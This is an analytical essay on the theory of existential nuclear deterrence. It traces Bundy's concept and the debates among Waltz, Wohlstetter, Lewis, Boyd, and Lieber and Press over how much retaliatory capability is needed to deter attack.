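# Existential Deterrence: Does Any Chance of Retaliation Suffice?

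## What existential deterrence claims

Existential deterrence is the idea that nuclear weapons prevent attack simply by existing. A leader considering an attack on a nuclear-armed state cannot rule out losing a city in retaliation. Hardly any gain would be worth that, so the leader does not attack. If this is right, it matters little which side has more warheads, what either government has said about when it would use them, or what war plans its generals keep. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, named the idea in the early 1980s.

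Deterrence means preventing an act through fear of its consequences. The Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lecture notes trace the word to criminal law, where lawyers applied it to punishments meant to set an example. If nuclear weapons deter reliably, their spread to more states is hardly a worry, but if they might make a catastrophic war more likely, governments have to ask how many weapons they need and of what type.

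The reasoning is almost as old as the bomb. Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued at a conference in September 1945 that the bomb would deter attack because the attacker could not avoid retaliation; an essay in The New York Review of Books recalls that he started from the fact that one bomb destroys one city. A year later, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that an attacker who must fear retaliation gains little by destroying the other side's cities a few hours or days before losing its own (quoted in Payne, 2018, *Nuclear Deterrence In a New Era*). Viner assumed that retaliation was certain, while Brodie required only that the attacker fear it. Much of the later dispute is about how much these two conditions differ.

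### The basic terms

Suppose that State B has twenty nuclear missiles and State A is considering an attack. A *disarming strike* is a first attack meant to destroy the rival's means of retaliation. In this case, A would fire at all twenty launchers at once, before B could use any of them. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate after a disarming strike, which B would have if five of its missiles were on a submarine that A could not find. *First-strike uncertainty* is the attacker's doubt that a disarming strike would destroy everything, which A would have if its satellites had located only eighteen of the launchers.

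First-strike uncertainty can exist without second-strike capability. Even if the two missing launchers are broken or were never finished, A can't be sure that B is unable to retaliate. Conversely, a submarine that A has never heard of lets B retaliate but gives A no reason to hesitate. In its 1957 report to President Eisenhower, the Gaither Committee accordingly tied deterrence to the *recognised* ability of a retaliatory force to survive.

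*Deterrence by punishment* prevents an act by threatening to inflict harm afterwards, as when B warns that it will destroy A's capital if A's army crosses the border. *Deterrence by denial* prevents an act by making it likely to fail, as when B fortifies the mountain passes so well that the army would probably never get through. Existential deterrence works by punishment. In nuclear strategy, "denial" often has a narrower sense. *ISSF Roundtable 13-9* (Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the school that wants to be able to fight and win a nuclear war while limiting the damage at home. Amadae, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, counts the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter among that school's members.

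### What Bundy wrote

Bundy's first statement came in "To Cap the Volcano", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1969, shortly before the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting strategic arms. He contrasted the analysts who calculated acceptable losses with the politicians who would have to answer for them. He argued that a real political leader would see in advance that a decision that would bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities was a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be worse than anything in history. Bundy was judging how much damage would be too much, assuming the bombs landed. He was not discussing a bomb that would probably never arrive.

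He took up the theme again at Harvard in 1978. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*, he called it "inhuman" for think-tank analysts to set acceptable levels of loss, said that the destruction of a single city would be unthinkably horrifying, and held that American defence required much less than parity. He credited the long peace partly to the fact that neither superpower shared the suicidal frenzy of Hitler's Germany, so his argument applied only to a certain kind of ruler. He also praised the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles and, in the newspaper's account, stabilised deterrence. His praise suggests that he thought deterrence needed more than the faintest chance of one bomb getting through, since a defence that stopped most of the missiles would otherwise hardly matter.

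Bundy introduced the word "existential" in "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books on 16 June 1983. He was reviewing the report of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on strategic forces, and a pastoral letter by the American Catholic bishops. According to CISSM's *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, the bishops had concluded that plans for mass nuclear attack broke the principles of just war and that deterrence was acceptable only provisionally. Bundy replied to both documents that much of the deterrent effect came from the terrible uncertainty of any resort to nuclear war, rather than from plans. He called this effect "existential" to distinguish it from strategic theories, declared policies and commitments to allies.

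"Existential Deterrence and Its Consequences" followed in 1984 in *The Security Gamble*, a collection edited by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Bundy was now answering critics: Wohlstetter, who had attacked the bishops' reasoning in *Commentary*, and Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1973 whether nuclear deterrence could last out the century. In both essays, Bundy assumed that each side had large numbers of thermonuclear weapons that would remain usable after the strongest possible first strike. He therefore relied on uncertainty about how large surviving arsenals would be used, who would control them, and where the fighting would stop, rather than about whether any weapons would survive.

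His readers noticed that this argument would let a government stop worrying about a great deal. Lawrence Freedman, the British historian of nuclear strategy, reviewed it under the title "I Exist, Therefore I Deter". In a passage quoted by Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, he called it "immensely seductive" because forces then have to pass only negative tests: they should not be vulnerable, provocative, disruptive of arms control or prone to accidents, and beyond that their numbers, location and targets make no difference. The requirement that forces not be vulnerable is easy to overlook but demanding.

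### Three claims under one name

People who invoke existential deterrence may be making any of three claims:

1. One nuclear detonation on its own soil is more damage than an attacker would accept.
2. A small probability of that detonation is enough to stop the attack.
3. The balance of forces between the two sides therefore does not matter.

A government could find one detonation intolerable and still accept a small chance of it, just as most people would refuse certain death but still drive to work. Wohlstetter stressed this difference in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a decade before Bundy's first article. He discussed an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, in which ten hydrogen bombs were enough to deter a far stronger enemy. Wohlstetter replied that the example sounded plausible because it rested on an unstated assumption that the ten bombs would reach the aggressor. His main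 objection was that they would probably not arrive after a surprise attack, though he added that shelters and civil defence might limit the damage if they did.

Bundy clearly believed that one detonation would do enough damage to deter. It is less clear whether states behave as if they believed this. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that American leaders describe a single terrorist bomb as intolerable, yet maintain forces designed for pre-emptive strikes on an enemy's arsenal, which implies that they would accept some risk of retaliation many times worse. Barnett complains that Americans who would be deterred by a few explosions assume without evidence that everyone else would be too.

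The claim that even a small chance of retaliation deters goes further than Bundy did in the passages that made existential deterrence famous, and some who borrowed the term from him did not make it either. Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, argued that the prospect of even one detonation on its soil deters the United States and undoubtedly deters other states. But Turner also held, as Barnett reports, that no first strike could ever destroy enough weapons to prevent retaliation, so he was treating that one detonation as practically certain. On this view, an attacker has so many doubts about accuracy, reliability and timing that it can be confident some retaliation will get through.

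*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press, 2021) uses "existential deterrence" for the school which holds that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter, even when a new nuclear power has no clear means of delivering its warheads. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that small arsenals suffice, leaned toward this view when he argued that leaders pay more attention to the possibility of being hit than to its probability. The term now covers a bolder doctrine than the one Bundy coined it for.

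Bundy thought that the balance of forces mattered little. He told his Harvard audience that the more the strategic balance changed, the more it was the same thing. William Schwartz and Charles Derber go as far as anyone in *The Nuclear Seduction*, which holds that since at least the mid-1960s the arms race had little to do with the risk of nuclear war. Two different arguments lead to this conclusion. Bundy made the first, which is that since the 1960s both superpowers' arsenals have been so large and so hard to destroy that no plausible change in numbers would spare the attacker. The second is that any chance of retaliation deters. If so, numbers don't matter for any nuclear state, however few its weapons, because no superiority can make an attacker completely certain of escaping retaliation. A person can accept the first argument for the United States and the Soviet Union without accepting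 that a state with six warheads in known locations can deter an attack.

### Four standards of sufficiency

Lieber and Press distinguish four standards for how much retaliatory capability is enough to deter an attack. The standards differ in what must survive a disarming strike and in how sure the attacker must be that it will survive.

| Standard | What must survive a disarming strike |
|---|---|
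| Existential deterrence | Nothing in particular, provided the attacker cannot rule out retaliation |
| Minimum deterrence | Plausibly, though not certainly, a few weapons that the defender can deliver |
| Assured retaliation | With near certainty, enough weapons to destroy several of the attacker's cities |
| Assured destruction | With certainty, enough weapons to destroy the attacker's society |

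Minimum deterrence and assured retaliation differ in the probability of retaliation, since a few weapons satisfy both. Assured destruction involves about the same probability as assured retaliation but far more damage. Other writers use "minimum deterrence" to mean a force of several hundred weapons guaranteed to survive any first strike, which would count in the table as at least assured retaliation.

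Assured destruction is the only one of the four standards that an American government turned into a published benchmark. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* reports that the staff of Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, thought it could support the policy by giving bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each enough warheads to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, said in 1996 that the standard was mainly a way to fend off the Air Force, which wanted more. Lieber and Press reject the three lower standards and, as Air University Press notes in its review, leave only this one intact.

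Bundy gave the least demanding standard its name, but the forces he assumed in 1983 and 1984 would have met the most demanding one, or come close. His assumption was reasonable at the time. Even Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate in the later decades of the Cold War, though they think accurate missiles have since changed that. Because the arsenals of those decades offered far more than a possibility of retaliation, the peace of the period cannot show by itself that a mere possibility deters.

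### Which acts the weapons might deter

The argument is strongest in the case considered so far, a nuclear attack on the homeland. After such an attack, the victim has little left to lose by striking back and may do so out of rage or under standing orders. The attacker's uncertainty is about whether the means of retaliation would survive.

A conventional invasion raises another doubt, which is whether the defender would use its nuclear weapons. They would still be intact, but using them would start a nuclear war that might destroy the defender as well. Bundy's appeal to uncertainty about what could happen was broad enough to include this doubt. At Harvard he dismissed the use of nuclear weapons in defence of NATO, but The Harvard Crimson quotes him as calling it "a very risky business" to contemplate overrunning Western Europe by conventional means. Critics think he overestimated how well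 this risk deters. Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, agrees with Lieber and Press that nuclear stalemate does not reliably deter conventional attack.

The doubt shrinks further when an attack is limited, because a nuclear reply would be far out of proportion. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, it had little reason to expect a nuclear reply over such remote islands. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Providence's *Solving the Nuclear Puzzle* (2020) explains that if nuclear war is unthinkable for both sides, neither would start one over a limited conventional attack, so such attacks become safer to make.

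The bare existence of nuclear weapons implies least about coercion, the use of threats to extract a concession. When both sides in a dispute have them, both have reason to be afraid, and the theory does not predict which will give way. When the target is an ally without weapons of its own, its protector must persuade everyone that it would risk its own cities for the ally's. Barnett holds that existential deterrence makes no provision for this, and that it would also leave American forces abroad more exposed to chemical and biological attack. Part of his objection concerns Turner's plan to store warheads at least three hundred miles from their launchers and release them only after an attack on the homeland, but the rest applies to Bundy too. A state that keeps weapons to avenge an attack on itself has not thereby promised to protect an ally, and Bundy had deliberately left such promises out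 of his definition.

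## The case that a small chance of one detonation is enough

The claim that a small chance of retaliation deters looks strongest when a powerful nuclear state is considering a disarming strike on a weak one. The weak state has no defence against the strike, and most of its weapons would probably not survive. Those who think it can still deter the attack argue that almost nothing a government could win by attacking is worth losing one of its large cities. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, contrasts nuclear war with conventional war, in which countries could gamble on victory because defeat would be distant and limited. A leader starting a nuclear war is unsure whether the country will survive, and few people would take that risk.

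A government also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. It can test missiles one at a time, but it can't find out beforehand whether hundreds of weapons launched together will all work against an enemy who is trying to hide. Waltz recalls that in 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

The arithmetic also favours the defender, who needs only one weapon to survive. Suppose State A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of State B's twenty missiles, and each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. A's chance of destroying all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, A would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent against each missile. A's chances are better if its successes are correlated, for example because one intelligence breakthrough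 reveals every launcher. Boyd cites a model by Lieber and Press in which an American strike had a chance "well above 95 percent" of destroying all twenty of China's silo-based long-range missiles. Proponents of existential deterrence hold that even then, the remaining chance of a few per cent that a missile survives is enough to deter an attack.

They conclude that a sane leader will not attack. Waltz writes that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world it must think success is certain. The earlier steps of the argument are hard to dispute, and they show that an attacker can never be certain of escaping retaliation. But the conclusion follows only if leaders also insist on certainty, and the best-known writers on this side rely on that premise to very different degrees.

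### How much must survive

Waltz thought that no attacker could learn enough to be confident of destroying even a small arsenal. It would have to be sure how many warheads there were, where each one was, and that the defender would not move or fire any before the strike landed. A poor state can make this harder at little cost. Waltz imagined one that deploys ten real weapons and ten dummies and lets its rivals infer a larger number. It would not need long-range missiles either, since it could send a bomb over a border by truck or attack a port from a small boat.

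Waltz's test case was China in the late 1970s. An analyst writing under the name Justin Galen had estimated that China had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, 60 to 80 intermediate-range missiles and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz answered that locating virtually all of them was not enough, because a few missiles might still hit Soviet cities, and a "low probability of carrying a highly destructive attack home" was sufficient to deter. He was inferring how Soviet leaders must have reasoned and offered no record that they did.

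In the next sentence he added that a state still needs some minimum force, whose size he could not specify. He also set three requirements for any deterrent, and merely possessing weapons does not meet them. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and the weapons must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use.

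Waltz moved between two standards. He required only that some weapons might survive when he argued that small arsenals deter, but he assumed second-strike capability when he argued that the balance of forces makes no difference. He kept to the more demanding standard later, in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, arguing that arsenals could become very small without changing the military relations of states, provided they stayed at or above "the second-strike level".

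Another difficulty is that Waltz later denied, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of his debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, he expected that a few well-chosen warheads would probably end a nuclear war quickly. Yet leaders are supposed to hold back because their losses might have no limit. Both can be true only if leaders fear something considerably worse than Waltz thought likely.

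Robert Jervis required much more than a small chance of one detonation. His book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) assumes that both sides have second-strike capability. In *Book Review Roundtable*, which Gavin introduces, Austin Long writes that the theory's logic does not function without this condition. Charles Glaser says that the logic does not fully extend to pairs of states that cannot destroy each other in retaliation, and that whether the United States should build defences against North Korea is therefore a separate question.

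Jervis did rely on a mere possibility, but it was that of escalation. Once both sides have forces that would survive a nuclear attack, there is always some chance that fighting between them will grow into a nuclear war, by decision or by accident. According to Glaser, this is why even very stable nuclear forces help deter conventional war. In this argument, it is uncertain whether a war would become nuclear, but if it did, both sides could destroy each other. In Waltz's Chinese example, the war is nuclear from the start, and the uncertainty is about whether the victim has any weapons left to fire.

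Even those who want a force that will survive disagree about its size. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2016), in *Remembrance of Things Past*, propose that the United States could manage with 311 nuclear weapons: 100 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 192 missiles on submarines, and 19 cruise missiles for its B-2 bombers. They argue that it would not matter if Russia kept more, because a surprise attack that destroyed every American land-based missile would still leave Russian cities exposed to the submarines. This applies Bundy's reason for dismissing the balance of forces, that enough weapons would survive, to a much smaller arsenal.

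Forsyth and colleagues prefer proportional deterrence to existential deterrence as a guide. Under this idea from French strategy, a state needs enough surviving weapons to do damage roughly equal to what the attacker would gain by conquering it. For France facing the Soviet Union, that meant being able to inflict losses of about 50 million people, or to strike 100 to 150 major cities. Forsyth (2012) quotes a similar rule from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted "the probable hurt" to "outbalance the probable gain". By this rule, a threat to one city protects a country only if the attacker values conquering it less than that city. Many small countries might be worth less than a city to a distant great power, but a large, rich country would not be.

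### Deterring without a second-strike capability

The political scientist Avery Goldstein took up a case that Jervis's theory leaves out, that of a state whose retaliation is not assured. He argued that such a state can still deter, because the attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed is enough to hold it back. On this view the burden of proof falls on the attacker. State A has to satisfy itself that none of State B's missiles would survive, and someone in A's government has to be willing to promise this to the leader.

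In 1981, Waltz observed that Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads. Even if Egypt somehow learned that the number was zero, it would not know how many days Israel needed to assemble a bomb from parts it might have on hand. So even an arsenal that might not exist could make an attacker hesitate.

A state can create this kind of doubt cheaply, by hiding weapons instead of building a fleet of submarines. But B has no reliable way to tell whether the doubt has lasted, because it can count its own missiles but can't see how sure A has become of their locations. Boyd reports that two Chinese analysts, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, worry that American leaders might wrongly believe they could neutralise China's retaliatory forces, and might then make nuclear threats, or do worse, out of "blind confidence". If that happened, China would have failed to deter the United States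 even though it could retaliate.

### The argument from nuclear terrorism

Boyd uses the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they buy, to judge how much risk American leaders will bear. The United States has spent heavily to protect itself against a single bomb. It installed radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and about 1,400 at its own ports. It paid to secure nuclear material abroad, has spent decades on missile defence, and invaded Iraq partly out of fear that Saddam Hussein was seeking a bomb again. Boyd infers that American leaders find even one detonation intolerable. A state that could detonate one bomb in an American city may therefore be able to deter the United States, no matter how many of its weapons a first strike had destroyed.

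Boyd then lowers the requirement further. American counterterrorism policy treats the mere possession of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, as a nuclear capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one device. Boyd puts China's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 1.8 tons, enough for some 225 devices by that measure. An American strike that destroyed every Chinese missile would probably miss some of this material. Engineers could build a crude weapon from it and send it to an American harbour on a pleasure boat months later. Boyd admits that this might well fail, since the United States would be searching hard for the bomb. But it could not search that hard for ever, and he thinks a cautious president would have to assume that the bomb would arrive.

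The inference from terrorists to states is weaker than it looks. Boyd himself raises the most important objection, that the stakes differ. Tolerating a risk of nuclear terrorism brings the United States nothing in return. A president would consider a first strike only to protect something vital, and might then accept a risk that would be unthinkable in peacetime. Boyd replies that one person could hardly hold both attitudes consciously, so one of them is probably insincere. But a gravely ill person may accept a dangerous operation that a healthy person would refuse, and both can be sincere.

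The purchases are also weaker evidence than Boyd needs. Heavy spending to prevent a detonation shows that a government thinks one would be terrible, but not that it would make every possible sacrifice to avoid a small chance of one. Closing the country's ports would make it harder to smuggle in a bomb, but no president has closed them. Boyd quotes a more careful judgement by Glaser and Steve Fetter, who wrote that even a small probability of losing a city would be too large to justify overthrowing a rogue leader. Boyd's evidence makes that judgement convincing for wars that the United States can choose not to fight, such as a war to overthrow a rogue leader. It is much weaker evidence of what a president would do if he believed that an enemy was about to launch its missiles.

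### Whether the victim would strike back

American policy also assumes that a terrorist with a bomb would use it, but a state that had lost its missiles and still had its cities might hold back, because a nuclear reply could destroy the cities too. Boyd describes a debate over this problem in South Africa, which secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, ostensibly to counter a threat from Soviet-backed and Cuban-backed forces in Angola. It planned to signal that it had the weapons and, as a last step, to threaten to use them on the battlefield. Officials could not agree on what to do if the threat failed. One thought South Africa should then "throw in the towel", since a nuclear strike would be suicidal and would give the Soviet Union every excuse to reply in kind.

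An attacker who guessed that a victim would reason like this might not fear its bombs. Waltz answered that no attacker could rely on that guess, because believing that the victim *may* retaliate is enough to deter it. Boyd adds that leaders might not act rationally after a national trauma, and that officers who had lost contact with the capital might fire without orders. Both answers have force, but they leave it uncertain whether the victim would retaliate, in addition to whether it could. If there is a one-in-five chance that at least one weapon survives and can reach its target, and a one-in-two chance that the victim would then use it, the attacker faces a one-in-ten chance of retaliation.

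In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) argued that deterrence does not require any intention to take revenge. He was responding to a paradox that David Gauthier, Gregory Kavka and other philosophers had been discussing. The best way to prevent an attack may be to sincerely intend to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would kill millions of people to no purpose. It then seems right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lewis accepted that this could happen in principle but called it "completely bogus" as a description of American policy.

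Lewis's reason was that a president would know so little after an attack. He would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He could therefore never know that he was choosing between useless vengeance and restraint. Lewis concluded that the government need only intend whatever counterattack would do some good, and that this was frightening enough, since even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unfired missiles would destroy much else. The enemy also could not know what the government intended, but did know that its war plans included "massive attack options". The enemy is therefore deterred by what the weapons could do, whatever their owners say or privately intend. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*,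 agrees that only a theory of existential deterrence can save any of the rationality of nuclear threats, though his own version leads him to call deterrence an ethical abomination.

Lewis specified that deterrence is easy for the owners of "an arsenal like ours". A president with thousands of surviving warheads could hope to destroy the enemy's remaining forces, but a leader with two warheads left could not, and firing them would invite the destruction of whatever survived the first strike. Unless one explosion shocked the attacker into stopping, retaliation would come close to the pure vengeance that Lewis thought no American president would knowingly have to choose. His argument therefore does little to explain how small arsenals deter, which is the most important case for a theory of existential deterrence.

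He did discuss one small arsenal, writing that the American nuclear threat of the late 1940s was "puny by present standards", yet he believed that it had deterred Stalin. If it did, the threat of a modest amount of nuclear damage can be enough. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949 and had no means of destroying the American stockpile before the United States could use it. Stalin therefore faced limited retaliation that would almost certainly have been available, rather than a small chance of retaliation.

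### What the argument takes for granted

Waltz argued that nuclear peace requires only that rulers shrink from catastrophic risks, not that they be rational. He thought that even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had grown cautious when punishment threatened their hold on power. But a ruler can dread catastrophe and still not see that it is possible, especially when the chance is small. If the generals report that they have found all of B's launchers, and nobody asks how they know, a real chance of retaliation will not deter the attack.

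The argument also assumes that the attacker can tolerate doing nothing. Wohlstetter had imagined Soviet leaders for whom waiting looked worse than striking, because of a disastrous defeat abroad, a spreading revolt, or fear of an American attack. Waltz found most of this absurd, because nobody had explained how a nuclear strike would rescue a collapsing regime, and other states would take care not to drive a nuclear power to desperation. But he conceded that it was not silly to think that the Soviet Union would strike first if it believed that the United States was about to do so. A state in that situation expects to suffer a nuclear attack if it waits, which raises the threshold chance, the lowest probability of retaliation at which attacking is worse than waiting.

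Finally, each government has to control its own weapons. A state that hides its warheads by scattering them must trust more people with them, although Waltz thought that small arsenals would be easy enough to guard. Sagan, his opponent in the debate, expected accidents, miscalculation and the habits of military organisations to cause a disaster eventually. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the contest unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Loose control is also awkward for the theory because an officer who might retaliate without orders adds to an attacker's doubts, as Boyd says, but might also fire after a false alarm, when there has been no attack to deter.

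## The case that deterrence needs far more than a possibility

Critics of existential deterrence argue that a government that wants its weapons to deter has to make sure that enough of them would survive an attack and reach the enemy, and that the enemy expects it to fire them. Wohlstetter made the first part of this case in 1958. By his account, almost everyone who wrote on the subject then, including Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron and Dean Acheson, believed that the superpowers' bombs had made general war irrational.

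### Owning bombs and being able to strike back

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* rests on a distinction between being able to strike first and being able to strike second. Almost any bomb is good enough for striking first. Wohlstetter pointed out that one outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so counting weapons before a war doesn't show what either side could do after a surprise attack. He applied this reasoning to Rovere's ten bombers. Even if each one were at a separate base, in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. That figure depends heavily on Rovere's assumption that the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles, a thousand for every bomber.

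Survival is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter thought a retaliating force must clear:

1. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime. Scattering weapons and loosening central control over them makes them harder to destroy but raises the risk of an accident.
2. It has to survive the attack. American bombers spent about 4 per cent of their time in the air in 1956, although many people believed that a third of them were airborne at any moment. Building more bases was a poor remedy, because a $16 million missile might wipe out an unprotected squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years.
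3. Somebody has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. An attacker could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres, which was a particular danger for submarines and airborne bombers.
4. The weapons need enough fuel to reach enemy territory. Most American bombers of the period depended in some way on overseas bases, which lay close to Soviet weapons.
5. They have to get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Wohlstetter expected a small force to suffer most here, because getting through might take large numbers.
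6. They have to destroy the target. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but Wohlstetter reckoned that it would take about sixty if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters.

A force is much more likely to get at least one weapon past the last five hurdles than any single weapon is to clear them all. Suppose that each of State B's twenty missiles has an even chance of clearing each hurdle. One missile then has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting its target, but if the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is about 47 per cent. At the third hurdle, however, a strike that cuts B's leader off from one launcher may cut him off from all of them. If the order reaches either every launcher or none, the chance drops to about 36 per cent, which an attacker would still be foolish to ignore. But if each missile has only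 a one-in-five chance at each hurdle, the chance that any of them hits its target falls below 1 per cent. So the hurdles can leave a small force with a serious chance of retaliating or almost none, depending on details that neither government knows well.

Wohlstetter denied that such ignorance protects the defender. An attacker can study the other side's weaknesses for months and choose the day, and it doesn't matter to him that the defender is unsure how accurate the attacking missiles are. As a warning, Wohlstetter recalled Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who told reporters on 3 December 1941 that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan". Japan attacked four days later. Wohlstetter's argument refutes the idea that the defender's uncertainty deters anyone, but it does less to weaken Goldstein's argument, which depends on the attacker's own doubt.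 Months of planning would reduce that doubt, but Wohlstetter did not show that they would remove it.

He also thought that exposed weapons could make an attack more likely. If each side could destroy the other's forces by going first, both would be like gunmen in a Western, whose only reasonable hope is to shoot first. Wohlstetter worried for this reason about the American Thor and Jupiter missiles bound for Europe. They were too vulnerable to retaliate but well placed to open a surprise attack, so they gave the Soviet Union a reason to destroy them early. Weapons like these increase the loss an attacker expects if it waits, but add little to the chance of retaliation. In a bad enough crisis, a state with a few exposed missiles might be in more danger than a state with none.

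Bundy's 1984 reply to Wohlstetter took it for granted that both superpowers could strike back after an attack. That is a good reply for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it doesn't help a state with ten bombers. Wohlstetter himself had seen that submarines would have a particular advantage in surviving an attack.

Wohlstetter is less persuasive on how much damage a state would accept. He noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. But Soviet leaders did not choose those losses, which came from a German invasion, so the recovery is little evidence of what leaders would risk by starting a war. Wohlstetter conceded in passing that a minor power could deter an attack on itself with a smaller retaliation than the United States would need, but he doubted that many minor powers could guarantee even that much.

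### What mere existence leaves open

Bundy's reply assumes that a large surviving arsenal is enough. Freedman's 1988 essay raised a difficulty that applies even to large arsenals. An arsenal can pass all the negative tests he described without giving anyone a reason to think its owner would use it in a particular dispute. Still, Freedman did not think nuclear deterrence was a sham. History News Network's *The deterrence myth* quotes his history of nuclear strategy: "The Emperor Deterrence may have no clothes, but he is still Emperor."

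The existence of a nuclear arsenal does not explain why anyone should believe a threat to use it. When two states can destroy each other, neither can convincingly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war over something smaller than its own survival. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round this, described in *Just Like Yesterday* (Avey 2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition. A state can take steps that raise the danger of nuclear war breaking out by chance, and the side more willing to live with that danger prevails. But a government must then decide which steps to take and when to stop, and having an arsenal does not settle either question. Russia's war in Ukraine shows how much is left to decide. In *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, Freedman (2025) observes that Vladimir Putin has looked for ways to convey nuclear menace, yet his opponents have passed several supposed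 red lines and Moscow has looked for non-nuclear ways to show its displeasure. Freedman supposes that Putin is keeping nuclear weapons for a threat to the existence of the state.

Deterrence is harder when a state is protecting an ally, because its own survival is not at stake until it intervenes. Wohlstetter reported in 1958 that Europeans had begun to doubt whether the United States would sacrifice itself to answer an attack on Europe alone. Writers still propose opposite remedies. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, argues that promises to protect allies are less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to the protector, and that the United States should leave unnecessary commitments of this kind now that its core allies could defend themselves. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Avey reviews, thinks that nuclear superiority made the promises believable, and that few allies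 would have trusted the United States if it had settled for parity. On both views, the mere existence of American weapons is not enough to protect an ally.

In a crisis, the side defending the status quo is usually expected to care more and so prevail. Avey points out that the two sides may disagree about which of them is the defender. During the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, each superpower could see itself as the defender and expect the other to back down first.

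The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that nuclear stalemate has transformed relations between great powers. Talmadge, Narang and colleagues, in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, call it the mainstream view and associate it with Waltz, Jervis and Glaser. Its defenders answer much of the preceding argument with Jervis's point that nobody has to make a believable threat if any fighting might get out of hand. Avey traces this danger to false alarms, unauthorised launches and misread manoeuvres, which leaders cannot fully control. The danger would also give an ally some protection, because an attack on it could escalate even if no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war on its behalf.

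Avey admits that the answer requires a lot of leaders. They must have so little control that the danger is real, yet see the danger in time and have enough control to stop. He also notes that this kind of fear is likely to be low when only one side has nuclear weapons, so it protects a state best against a nuclear-armed rival.

### A deterrent that has to hold in wartime

According to Avey, Lieber and Press think a disarming strike even on a small and exposed arsenal is dangerous enough to deter anyone from launching it in peacetime. Their objection to existential deterrence concerns what happens once a war has begun.

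Suppose B is losing a conventional war against A. B may use a nuclear weapon, or threaten to, in order to force a halt, which Lieber and Press call coercive nuclear escalation. If A's leaders leave B's twenty missiles alone, they may be hit by all of them, but if they strike first, they may be hit by only one or two. The chance of retaliation that ruled out an attack in peacetime can now look like a smaller risk than waiting. Lieber and Press describe the Soviet arsenal of the 1950s, in words that Avey quotes, as "a double-edged sword". It made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but in a war it would have vastly increased the damage to the Soviet Union, because the Americans would have had every reason to destroy the arsenal at once. They apply the same logic to China's historically small arsenal.

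Lieber and Press rely largely on American plans to assess how the Soviet build-up affected American strategy. Campbell Craig and S. M. Amadae summarise their chronology in a review for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The Soviet Union had an existential deterrent from 1950 to 1955, a minimum deterrent from 1956 to 1960 and assured retaliation from 1962 to 1964, and from 1965 both sides had assured destruction. In the early years, the United States planned an overwhelming pre-emptive strike in case the Soviet Union threatened to attack, so neither an existential nor a minimum deterrent had persuaded American planners to give up the idea of a disarming strike. Assured retaliation did not fully persuade them either. American leaders in the 1960s still hoped to be able to win a war by a rapid disarming strike, and the United States developed weapons that could threaten the Soviet retaliatory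 force.

Readers disagree about whether Lieber and Press accept assured retaliation as enough. The review in Air University Press interprets them as rejecting it too. Avey says it is the standard they require, quoting their description of a force that "cannot be destroyed in any conceivable disarming strike". On either reading, they think deterrence needs far more than a possibility of retaliation.

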